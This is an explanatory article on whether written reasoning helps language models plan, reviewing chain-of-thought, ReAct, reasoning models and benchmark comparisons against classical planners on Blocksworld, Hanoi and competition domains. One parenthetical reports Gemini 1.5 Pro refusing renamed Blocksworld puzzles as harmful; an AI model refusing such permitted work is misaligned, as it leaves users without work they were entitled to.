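# Whether planning in words helps language models reach their goals, and why their reasoning is hard to steer

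## What it means for a language model to plan in words

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. Such models answer questions and write software. A model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, passing its actions to an environment and returning the results. An agent can search the web, edit files or move objects in a simulated house. Many models write something before they answer or act, such as a few lines of arithmetic, pages of trial and error, or a list of steps to carry out. Researchers disagree about whether this text is how the model reaches its goal or is largely a by-product. The answer also varies between models, so results from 2023 may not hold for later ones.

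### Text as working memory

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023) writes this probability as P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). A sampling procedure picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, where it stays unchanged, and the network runs again on the longer text.

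Whatever the model writes before its answer therefore becomes part of the input to the answer. For a question Q, a stretch of reasoning R and an answer A, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigate through Enigmatic Labyrinth A Survey of Chain of Thought Reasoning*, give a formula that, leaving out the fixed instructions in the prompt, comes to

p(R, A | Q) = p(R | Q) · p(A | Q, R).

The model first samples the reasoning R, then an answer A given that reasoning. The formula allows the answer to depend on R but does not require it. A model could have nearly the same p(A | Q, R) whatever R contained, in which case the reasoning would have little effect on the answer.

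The structure of language models gives a reason to expect that writing out a plan contributes to their computation. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. At each layer, the computation for one token can use what the layer below produced for that token and earlier ones, so information only moves upwards within a single run of the network. A longer input adds computation within each layer but does not add layers, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task*. Writing a token lets information return to the bottom, because the top of the network determines the token, which then becomes input for the next run. This is why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes such text as a form of working memory.

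He and colleagues tested the idea on a task similar to following cups in a shell game. The input is a list of rearrangements of five objects, and the answer is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing them all in order. A random guess is right one time in 60. A model that writes down the running result after each rearrangement only has to work out one small step at a time. Small transformers that learned to do this solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 rearrangements. When the experimenters erased the running results, accuracy fell to chance. Models that never wrote running results solved only short lists, though deeper networks could solve somewhat longer ones.

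The same paper proves a general limit on accuracy when a model's reasoning is replaced with text that does not depend on what the reasoning contained, such as filler. Accuracy then cannot exceed the task's "ceiling", the best that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size could achieve. The amount of text also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, a 2023 theoretical paper, finds that models gain little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and more if it grows in proportion to the length.

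These results concern tasks that are too large for one run of the network. On a short task, one run may be enough, and a model that still reasons in writing does so without needing to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as distinct from a necessity. Even when a model needs to reason in writing, the text isn't necessarily a full or honest account of its reasoning. The proofs of He and colleagues hold even if no human can read the text.

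### From prompted reasoning to trained reasoning

Chain-of-thought is the text a model writes between receiving a task and giving its answer or action. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) elicited it by putting a few solved problems, typically eight, in the prompt (the text the model receives) and spelling out the intermediate steps in each. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples without these steps, the model answered 27. After examples with them, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the method more than doubled the success rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It helped only models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and on one-step problems it helped little or did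 some harm.

Reasoning of this kind draws only on what the model already has, so an invented fact near the start can spoil everything after it. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model gather information from its environment between thoughts. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Formally, *ReAct* enlarges the set of actions 𝒜 to 𝒜 ∪ ℒ, where ℒ is the space of language. A thought is an action from ℒ that changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation, but becomes part of the context for all later thoughts and actions. In ALFWorld, a household game played through text, a thought can break a goal into parts or note which part comes next. With one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of ALFWorld games by 34 percentage points.

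Prompting leaves the network unchanged, but reasoning models are made by training it further, usually with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. After this training, the model writes a long chain-of-thought without examples to copy. OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems in that year's AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with one attempt at each, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent on each problem.

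Rewarding a language model for correct answers evidently doesn't quite train it to write reasoning that people can follow. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a model called R1-Zero was trained. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a rule-based program rewarded correct final answers and the use of tags to mark off the reasoning. The training strengthened responses that scored above their group's average. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew longer without any instruction to do so, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When the company added a reward for keeping to one language, performance dropped slightly.

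### When a plan is valid

A plan is a sequence of actions or stages of work intended to reach a goal. Whether a paragraph of advice is a good plan can be a matter of taste. Automated planning, a field much older than language models, avoids this problem by using tasks where a program can check the answer.

Such a task begins with states. A state is the set of facts true at some moment, and any fact not in the set counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. The transition function γ gives the state that follows. In the definition of Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, with the notation slightly simplified,

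γ(s, a) = (s ∖ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

if the preconditions of action a hold in state s. If they do not, γ(s, a) is undefined. A starting state and a goal complete the task. A plan is valid when every action is possible at its turn and the final state meets the goal. Researchers usually write all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation for actions, their preconditions and effects, the starting state and the goal.

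The standard toy example is Blocksworld, which *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) uses to test GPT-4 and its predecessors. A hand moves blocks one at a time. A block is clear if nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it. The hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear. Lifting a block from the table is called "pick up", and lifting it from another block is called "unstack". The hand can then put the block down on the table or stack it on a clear block.

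Take three blocks. Blue sits on orange, while orange and red stand on the table. The goal is a tower with red at the bottom, orange in the middle and blue on top. Here is a fluent plan:

> The blue block is already on the orange block, so only the orange block has to move. Pick up the orange block, then stack it on the red block.

The observation about blue is correct and the wording is sensible, but the plan fails at its first action. Orange is not clear, because blue is on it. The precondition of "pick up orange" does not hold, γ is undefined, and the rest of the plan never gets a chance. A valid plan has to undo part of the goal and restore it later:

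| Step | Action | Arrangement afterwards | Clear blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Blue on orange; red on the table | Blue, red |
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Hand holds blue | Orange, red |
| 2 | Put down blue | All three on the table | All three |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Hand holds orange | Blue, red |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Orange on red; blue on the table | Orange, blue |
| 5 | Pick up blue | Hand holds blue; orange on red | Orange |
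| 6 | Stack blue on orange | Blue on orange on red | Blue |

The fluent plan lacks the two right-hand columns. Hu and Shu observed in 2023 that chain-of-thought reasoning in Blocksworld typically listed actions without describing the blocks after each one, which often led to impossible states.

A valid plan need not be the shortest one. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, the checker correctly accepted a six-action plan from GPT-4, although four actions would have been enough. GPT-4 had moved a block that was not in the way.

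### Soundness and completeness

A checker tests one plan at a time, whereas soundness and completeness are properties of the method that produces the plans. A method is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists.

An ordinary search program can guarantee that any plan it returns is valid and that it will find a plan if one exists. Three blocks and a hand allow only 22 states, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with a block in it. A program can start from the initial state, apply every possible action, do the same from each new state, and stop when it reaches the goal. Its plans are valid because it takes only possible actions, and it cannot miss a reachable goal because it would eventually visit every reachable state. This search takes much longer as blocks are added. Ten blocks already allow about 59 million arrangements with the hand empty, which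 is why serious planning software is designed to search selectively.

Sampling likely text provides neither guarantee. The probabilities come from training on text and on rewarded answers, and no step of the sampling loop checks a precondition or computes γ. An impossible action may therefore be the most probable continuation, as "pick up the orange block" might well be in the example above. The model may learn to track the blocks accurately, but even a very small error rate on the tasks someone has tried doesn't guarantee valid plans on others. Completeness fails because the model writes one continuation and stops, with no record of the possibilities it has left out. More samples raise the odds of finding a valid plan, but no number of failed samples shows that none exists.

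*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a comparison from 2025, runs every plan through VAL, a program that checks plans against the PDDL description, and discards those that fail. This makes the model and checker together sound, but they are still incomplete, since discarding bad plans does not produce good ones. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) complained that methods for planning with language models were giving up both soundness and completeness and wasting computation. They instead had the model write code for the search.

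A program written by a language model can be proven correct. In September 2026, Stein and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol write programs meant to solve every task in a given domain, along with proofs that they do. Lean, a proof-checking language, accepted the proofs for 12 of 13 domains. Each proof covers all tasks that satisfy stated constraints, however large the tasks are. The proofs don't guarantee that plans the model writes out directly will work.

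### What an experiment has to separate

All the plans so far have been explicit, meaning that the model writes them out and a person can read and edit them. Planning may also be implicit, shaping the output without appearing as a plan, and there is some evidence of this inside networks. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) also calls planning implicit when a model writes a plan and carries it out in a single response. Here that counts as explicit, because the plan is written out. A ReAct agent may plan explicitly or implicitly, depending on whether its thoughts set out future steps or only comment on the current one.

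For written reasoning and plans, experimenters have four things to find out:

- Does the text raise success? They run the same model on the same tasks with and without it.
- Does its content matter? They replace it with filler, or scramble or falsify it, and see whether the results change.
- Do later actions follow it? They compare what the agent planned with what it did.
- Can people direct it? They give instructions about the reasoning, or edit it, and look for the intended change in both text and behaviour.

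A higher success rate does not by itself show that planning helped, because asking a model for a plan changes several things at once. The model generates more tokens, and so does more computation. Writing the plan may also help the model use relevant knowledge. If the prompt contains examples, those may help by themselves. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2024 critique, attributes ReAct's gains to the similarity between the examples and the task.

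Wei and colleagues ran controls to test why writing out reasoning improved the model's answers. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning, which supplied extra tokens without content. In another, it gave its answer first and wrote the reasoning afterward, too late to affect the answer. Both did about as well on GSM8K as no reasoning, so for the models of 2022, the gain depended on writing actual steps before the answer.

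It is still unclear how the steps help. He and colleagues erased the chain-of-thought of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Scrambling the tokens lowered accuracy just as much, but shuffling whole sentences did not lower it. When they kept only the beginning of the text, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. The models clearly needed the content, but when answering, they could read off a result without following the argument in order. An agent might use a plan the same way, picking up from it where an object is and ignoring the sequence of steps.

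To show that the plan itself guides the agent, an experimenter has to vary the plan and keep everything else the same. One way is to give the same model two workable plans for the same task and see which one it carries out. Success rates would not show this, because an agent could ignore both plans and still succeed every time.

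## Formal planning problems: from GPT-4's failures to parity with dedicated planners

Formal planning tasks show most clearly how language models' planning has changed, because a program can check every plan and dedicated planning software can attempt the same tasks. In 2023 the best model failed most puzzles with three to five blocks. By 2026 one model solved slightly more tasks than the best planning software in the comparison, and models were writing valid plans of more than 500 actions.

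### GPT-4 and the renamed blocks

In their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 and four older models the rules of a domain, a starting state and a goal, and checked every plan with the program VAL. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid. It did best in Blocksworld, where it solved 34.3% of 600 tasks when the prompt included one solved example. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, it solved 14%. An example that tracked the state of the blocks after each action raised the Blocksworld score only to 35.6%. Training GPT-3 on other Blocksworld tasks raised its score from 1% to about 20%. People did far better than any of the models on the same kind of task.

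The same study also renamed the task's actions and facts. "Mystery Blocksworld" uses misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up", and another version uses random strings. The preconditions and effects stay the same, so any valid plan for the original task remains valid once the names are translated. A search program doesn't use the meanings of the words, so it does equally well whatever the names. GPT-4's score fell from 34.3% to 4.3% with misleading names and to 2% with random ones. *PlanBench* (2022), the same group's collection of planning tests, attributes GPT-4's successes on the ordinary tasks to pattern matching more than to reasoning.

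The drop shows that GPT-4 depended on the names. It is weaker evidence about how GPT-4 handled ordinary blocks, since a person who plans well with blocks would probably make more mistakes with nonsense words for "clear" and "holding". The effect can be gradual. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the facts in Blocksworld without changing the underlying tasks, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with complete renaming. The model they tested never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions.

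### What o1 changed

The reasoning model o1 did far better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested an early release, o1-preview, on the same 600 Blocksworld tasks. It solved 97.8%, while the best ordinary model in the study, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. On the version with misleading names, o1-preview solved 52.8% and no ordinary model reached 5%. (Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt these tasks, on the grounds that answering would be harmful.) With new random names, o1-preview solved 37.3%.

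o1-preview did much worse on larger tasks, solving 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld tasks that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions each. The researchers also made 100 tasks unsolvable by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. o1-preview correctly called 27 of them impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. When the names were random, it also declared 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible.

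o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds per ordinary Blocksworld task. Fast Downward, a widely used planning program, solved all 600 tasks in 0.12 seconds each. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the group's first report on o1, therefore argued that evaluations should measure efficiency, cost and guarantees as well as accuracy.

Other domains were harder for the models of that period. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 tasks from five domains used in past planning competitions. The best models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, each solved 63.4% of the tasks, while the planner Fast Downward failed on only two. The models did well on tasks with blocks and lifts but badly on those with a robot bartender, which must keep track of which glasses are clean and can hold only one object at a time.

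### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models fail once puzzles grow beyond a certain size. They tested the models on four puzzles, of which the Tower of Hanoi became the best known. The solver must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks, began to fail at around eight and then dropped to zero. As puzzles approached the size at which the models failed completely, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

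*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects to making models write out every move. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The comment adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a simple rule determines each move. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another reply, interprets the drop in reasoning length as a sign that the models could tell the task was beyond them.

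The models had enough room to write out the answers they failed to give at eight or ten disks. Even at ten tokens a move, the 1,023 moves for ten disks would take about 10,000 tokens, and the models had 64,000. A model that can write a correct program for the puzzle has the algorithm, and supplying the algorithm made no difference, so the weak point was probably carrying out a long series of simple steps in text. But Claude also failed at a puzzle with a much shorter solution, an 11-move version of getting pairs of people across a river under restrictions. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of that puzzle.

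Newer models fail in a similar way, though often on larger puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports sharp collapses in tests that include GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models without tools each had 3% accuracy on reasoning tasks of depth 127. On tasks where accuracy without tools was about 1%, letting a model write and run code raised accuracy to 88%.

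### Frontier models against planning software

These puzzles test whether a model can execute a known procedure, while a planning competition also tests whether it can find a plan. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks or 470 lift passengers. The first version of the paper compared DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with LAMA, a strong planner. The revised version of May 2026, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added older and newer models and stronger planning software.

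Each prompt contained the PDDL files for the task, solved examples from two other domains, and a checklist of requirements for the plan. The models had no tools and one attempt per task. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan, which did not have to be the shortest. LAMA had 30 minutes per task, one processor core and 8 GiB of memory.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The tested versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 date from April and August 2025, only four months apart. Gemini led the best planner by only 11 tasks, with a single attempt at each task. Another run or another set of tasks could reverse that lead, so the result is better described as parity.

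The totals conceal large differences between domains. GPT-5 and LAMA finished one task apart overall, but they solved different tasks:

| Domain | Goal | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 10 | 10 | 3 |
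| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | | 204 | 205 | 152 |

Spanner, where GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15, suggests one reason. The worker walks along a one-way path to the gate, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. Anyone who notices this can solve every task by picking up all the spanners on the way. A general search program has no such rule and can waste time on plans in which the worker has already walked past a spanner it needs.

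Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, 14 fewer than before. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its total and DeepSeek R1 about 40%, falling from 157 to 93. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 155 to 146, but larger changes in individual domains partly offset each other. With random names, it solved more Blocksworld tasks (28 against 21) and far fewer Miconic tasks (9 against 23). It also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks that it solved. The models sometimes recognised a familiar domain from its rules alone, so renaming does not entirely rule out help from training data. Even so, the newest model's results on much larger problems show no collapse like GPT-4's fall from 34% to 2% on tiny ones.

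Several of the valid plans had more than 500 actions, and GPT-5's longest had 1,729. A single impossible action would have invalidated any of these plans. The language models also needed far more computing resources than a planner. The experiments cost about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 answered every task within 30 minutes. DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of GPU memory, over a hundred times the ordinary memory that LAMA was allowed.

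### How errors compound

A simple calculation shows why long plans are demanding. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of all the others, and never repairs a mistake, then a plan of n steps is valid with probability

P(valid) = pⁿ.

At 99% accuracy per step, a 200-step plan succeeds 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 82% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the question round and asks how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen rate s. Solving pᴴ = s for the length H gives

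H = ln s / ln p.

For a success rate of one half, H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Improving per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on short tasks, therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible. This may partly explain why scores on large planning tasks rose so abruptly. A 1,729-step plan would have about a 3 in 100 million chance of being valid at 99% accuracy, and about an 18% chance at 99.9%.

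Real errors are not independent, and the same paper shows one reason. In its experiments, summarised in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models of several sizes looked up values and kept a running sum, a task that requires no planning. Accuracy per step declined as the task went on, and errors already in the text made further errors more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but it disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before each answer, so here chain-of-thought did more than slightly raise the accuracy of each step.

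The size of the whole problem matters too. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same place in both. o1-preview's Blocksworld results depart even further from a constant error rate. It solved 97.8% of the 600 easier tasks, which needed between 2 and 16 actions. If those tasks averaged ten actions, its accuracy per action was about 99.8%, and at that rate it should complete even a 40-action plan about 91% of the time. But it solved only 23.6% of the tasks that needed 20 to 40 actions. Those tasks also had more blocks, so each choice was probably harder.

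Some failures look more like a capacity limit than an accumulation of small errors. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how well models count repeated items. One frontier model was almost always right up to 317 items, but its accuracy then collapsed over a narrow range of lengths. With a constant error rate per item, a model that is right 95% of the time at 300 items would still be right half the time at about 4,000. The limit also depended on the list's formatting. One model could count to 89 when the items were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

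*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction, so the model only has to get the number of moves right, and counting errors explain much of the result. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B all became less accurate once the solution exceeded about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues explain this decline with the same formula, using a small chance of miscounting at each position, but the formula cannot produce GPT-5-mini's peak in accuracy at length 50. In long corridors the models often repeated the same action or piece of reasoning until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

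Differences in model and task format may explain why SokoBench found a 25-move limit while GPT-5 wrote valid plans of hundreds of actions. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than GPT-5. SokoBench also draws the corridor in characters, which the model has to count. PDDL names every location and lists which ones are adjacent, so a model can follow the names without counting. The 25-move limit therefore applies to these models with these drawings, and is weak evidence of how far ahead language models can plan in general.

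The formula also ignores that a model can correct mistakes in its reasoning before it commits to a plan, and that some mistakes are not visible when they happen. In Sokoban, for example, the rules allow a player to push a box into a corner, but if the box belongs elsewhere, no later move can save the plan. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not an established law. In the studies it covers, long runs tended to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers could not yet predict which.

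### What the comparison leaves open

The jump in performance from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 coincides with the introduction of long written reasoning, but Corrêa and colleagues compared whole generations of models, which also differ in training. Nobody ran GPT-5 on these tasks with its reasoning removed, so the results show how well the newer models plan but not how much the written reasoning contributes.

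Closer comparisons give mixed results. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3, giving both models in each pair the same number of tokens. The models without thinking did as well or better on small puzzles, thinking helped on medium ones, and all the models failed on large ones. In Goebel and Zips's tests, thinking raised Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 58.1% to 63.4%, a difference of five tasks. But their prompt asked every model to explain its strategy and justify each action, so even the version without thinking wrote some reasoning. For plain counting, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in how far they could count was zero, and with reasoning on they used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

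Chain-of-thought may help with some parts of planning more than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen, Gemma and Granite models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Chain-of-thought and larger size both improved answers about whether an action is possible and what state follows from it. Neither helped much with questions about whether a state can be reached at all, or about landmarks, the facts that every valid plan must make true at some point. A model with these strengths and weaknesses could write good plans for many solvable tasks and still, like o1-preview, produce confident plans for impossible ones. It is unknown whether the much larger frontier models show the same pattern.

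The comparison also relies on VAL to identify the valid plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without a checker its user would not know which ones. A planner that fails usually runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a language model may return what looks like a complete plan but includes an impossible action.

Much stronger models have come out since Gemini 3.1 Pro, so current ones could probably solve more than 245 tasks. Some of the researchers have nevertheless moved away from using the model as the planner. Seipp said in a 2026 talk that doing so is still rarely the best choice, even though the latest models beat the strongest planners in several domains. The talk was at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs*, part of ICAPS, the main academic conference on automated planning. Seipp recommended having models build planners instead. In *LeanPlan*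 (October 2026), Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write the rules that guide a search program, with machine-checked proofs that the search returns the shortest plans. The resulting planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, against 221 for Scorpion, the leading program for finding shortest plans.

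## Chain-of-thought and agent loops under an automatic plan checker

In October 2026, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues gave the same models the same tasks with and without written reasoning, and ran every plan through a checker (*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*). Chain-of-thought probably helped three of the four models, while more elaborate prompts and agent loops showed no clear benefit. The models were old by then, but researchers had invented these methods for models of that kind and had been arguing about the methods since 2022.

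### ReAct and its examples

Much of the early case for reasoning in agents rests on the ReAct paper, in which Yao and colleagues compared two versions of an agent built on Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model. Both versions were prompted with the same examples of a person solving household tasks in ALFWorld, but only one prompt included the person's written thoughts. On 134 new games, the agent succeeded 71% of the time with the best of six prompts that included thoughts and 45% with the best prompt that didn't. Even with the worst prompt that included thoughts, it succeeded 48% of the time. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, including thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%.

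The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter. When they covered only the state of the surroundings and what remained to be done, the best ALFWorld result dropped from 71% to 53%. Results on factual questions were mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought without searching and 28.7% for a plain prompt. On Fever, a fact-checking test, ReAct beat chain-of-thought by 60.9% to 56.3%.

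In 2024 *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* challenged this account. Its experiments used ALFWorld again, with newer models, and altered the examples in the prompt one feature at a time. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
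| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One example from another type of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

The GPT models did better when the thoughts came all at once, so they did not benefit from mixing thoughts with actions. They also did about as well, or better, when the thoughts held no information about the task. But every model nearly always failed when both examples came from another type of task, even though the types share most of their actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate on tasks that required putting away two objects fell from 52% to 9% when its examples showed how to put away one. The paper concludes that ReAct works because its examples resemble the task, and the published version, *Do Think Tags Really Help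 LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri et al., 2025), keeps that conclusion.

The last row of the table is strong evidence that these models needed closely matching examples. But it does not explain Yao and colleagues' result, because their two versions had the same examples and still differed by 26 points. The critique reports no run that removes only the thoughts. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the table, did depend on what the thoughts contained. With the stock phrase, it went from 34 successes in 60 games to 18.

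### How far a worked example carries

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) used Blocksworld to test whether chain-of-thought examples teach a model a procedure it can apply to larger and different tasks. They tried prompts ranging from very general to very narrow on an easy type of task, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such tasks without examples, and 5.0% when "let's think step by step" was added. With examples that justified each action and gave the resulting state, a format that would suit any PDDL domain, it solved 6.9%. With examples of exactly this stacking task, it solved 59.3%.

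The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell sharply as the test stacks grew towards 20 blocks. A model that had learned the procedure should have done better on the taller stacks, since each extra block only requires repeating the same two actions. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples.

One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Another prompt demonstrated a fairly general method, which solves any Blocksworld task by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. With this prompt, GPT-4 solved 51.3% of the easy stacking tasks, against 6.1% with ordinary Blocksworld examples that had no reasoning. The prompt brought no meaningful improvement on the full range of Blocksworld tasks.

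Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, disputed the idea that language models cannot generalise in Blocksworld. They trained a version of Gemini 1.0 on shortest plans, and it solved 96% of tasks with 3 to 7 blocks and 67% of those with 8 to 20. Both findings can be right, because training on thousands of plans is a much stronger intervention than putting a few worked examples in a prompt.

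### Fifty tasks with hidden rules

By 2026, researchers had tested individual methods, usually on one kind of task. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared nine methods on the same 50 tasks, without giving the models any examples. GPT-5 translated each task's PDDL description, which the models never see, into plain English, and the researchers checked the translations by hand. Three of the five domains are standard: Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The two new ones involve assigning patients to hospital beds and traffic to servers. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones, and the shortest valid plans range from 2 to 63 actions.

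In one of the server tasks, two servers share some traffic. The goal is to have everything on the first server and the second one switched off. The second server can't be switched off while it is handling traffic, so a valid plan first releases that traffic, then assigns it and one waiting batch to the first server, and finally switches off the second.

The four models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The GPT versions date from July and August 2024. The researchers deliberately left out reasoning models, which already do in training part of what these prompts ask for. They tried six ways of prompting for a complete plan:

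- Direct prompting asks for the plan at once.
- Zero-shot chain-of-thought first asks the model to think step by step, then to write the plan.
- Plan-and-Solve first asks for 4 to 10 subgoals.
- Step-Back first asks for 6 to 12 constraints that apply to the task.
- Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its draft for up to three rounds.
- Tree of Thoughts builds the plan a few actions at a time. At each of six stages, the model proposes three ways to continue each partial plan and scores them from 0 to 10. The program keeps the two best partial plans, and at the end the model completes the better one.

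They also tried three agent loops: ReAct, Reflexion and Critic. Reflexion adds a memory of short lessons, which the model writes after each malformed call. Critic adds a second call to the same model to approve or reject each proposed action. Testing four models with nine methods on 50 tasks took 1,800 attempts.

### Why acting should not make things worse

The six prompting strategies ran offline: the model read the whole description and returned either a complete plan or the word "unsolvable". The three loops ran online, through calls to a simulator. Some calls inspect the rules, the objects or the current state, and others carry out an action. If an action's preconditions do not hold, the attempt ends in failure, whereas a misspelled name only produces an error message. On a solvable task, the agent can make at most

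K = max(20, 3L*)

calls, where L* is the length of the shortest valid plan.
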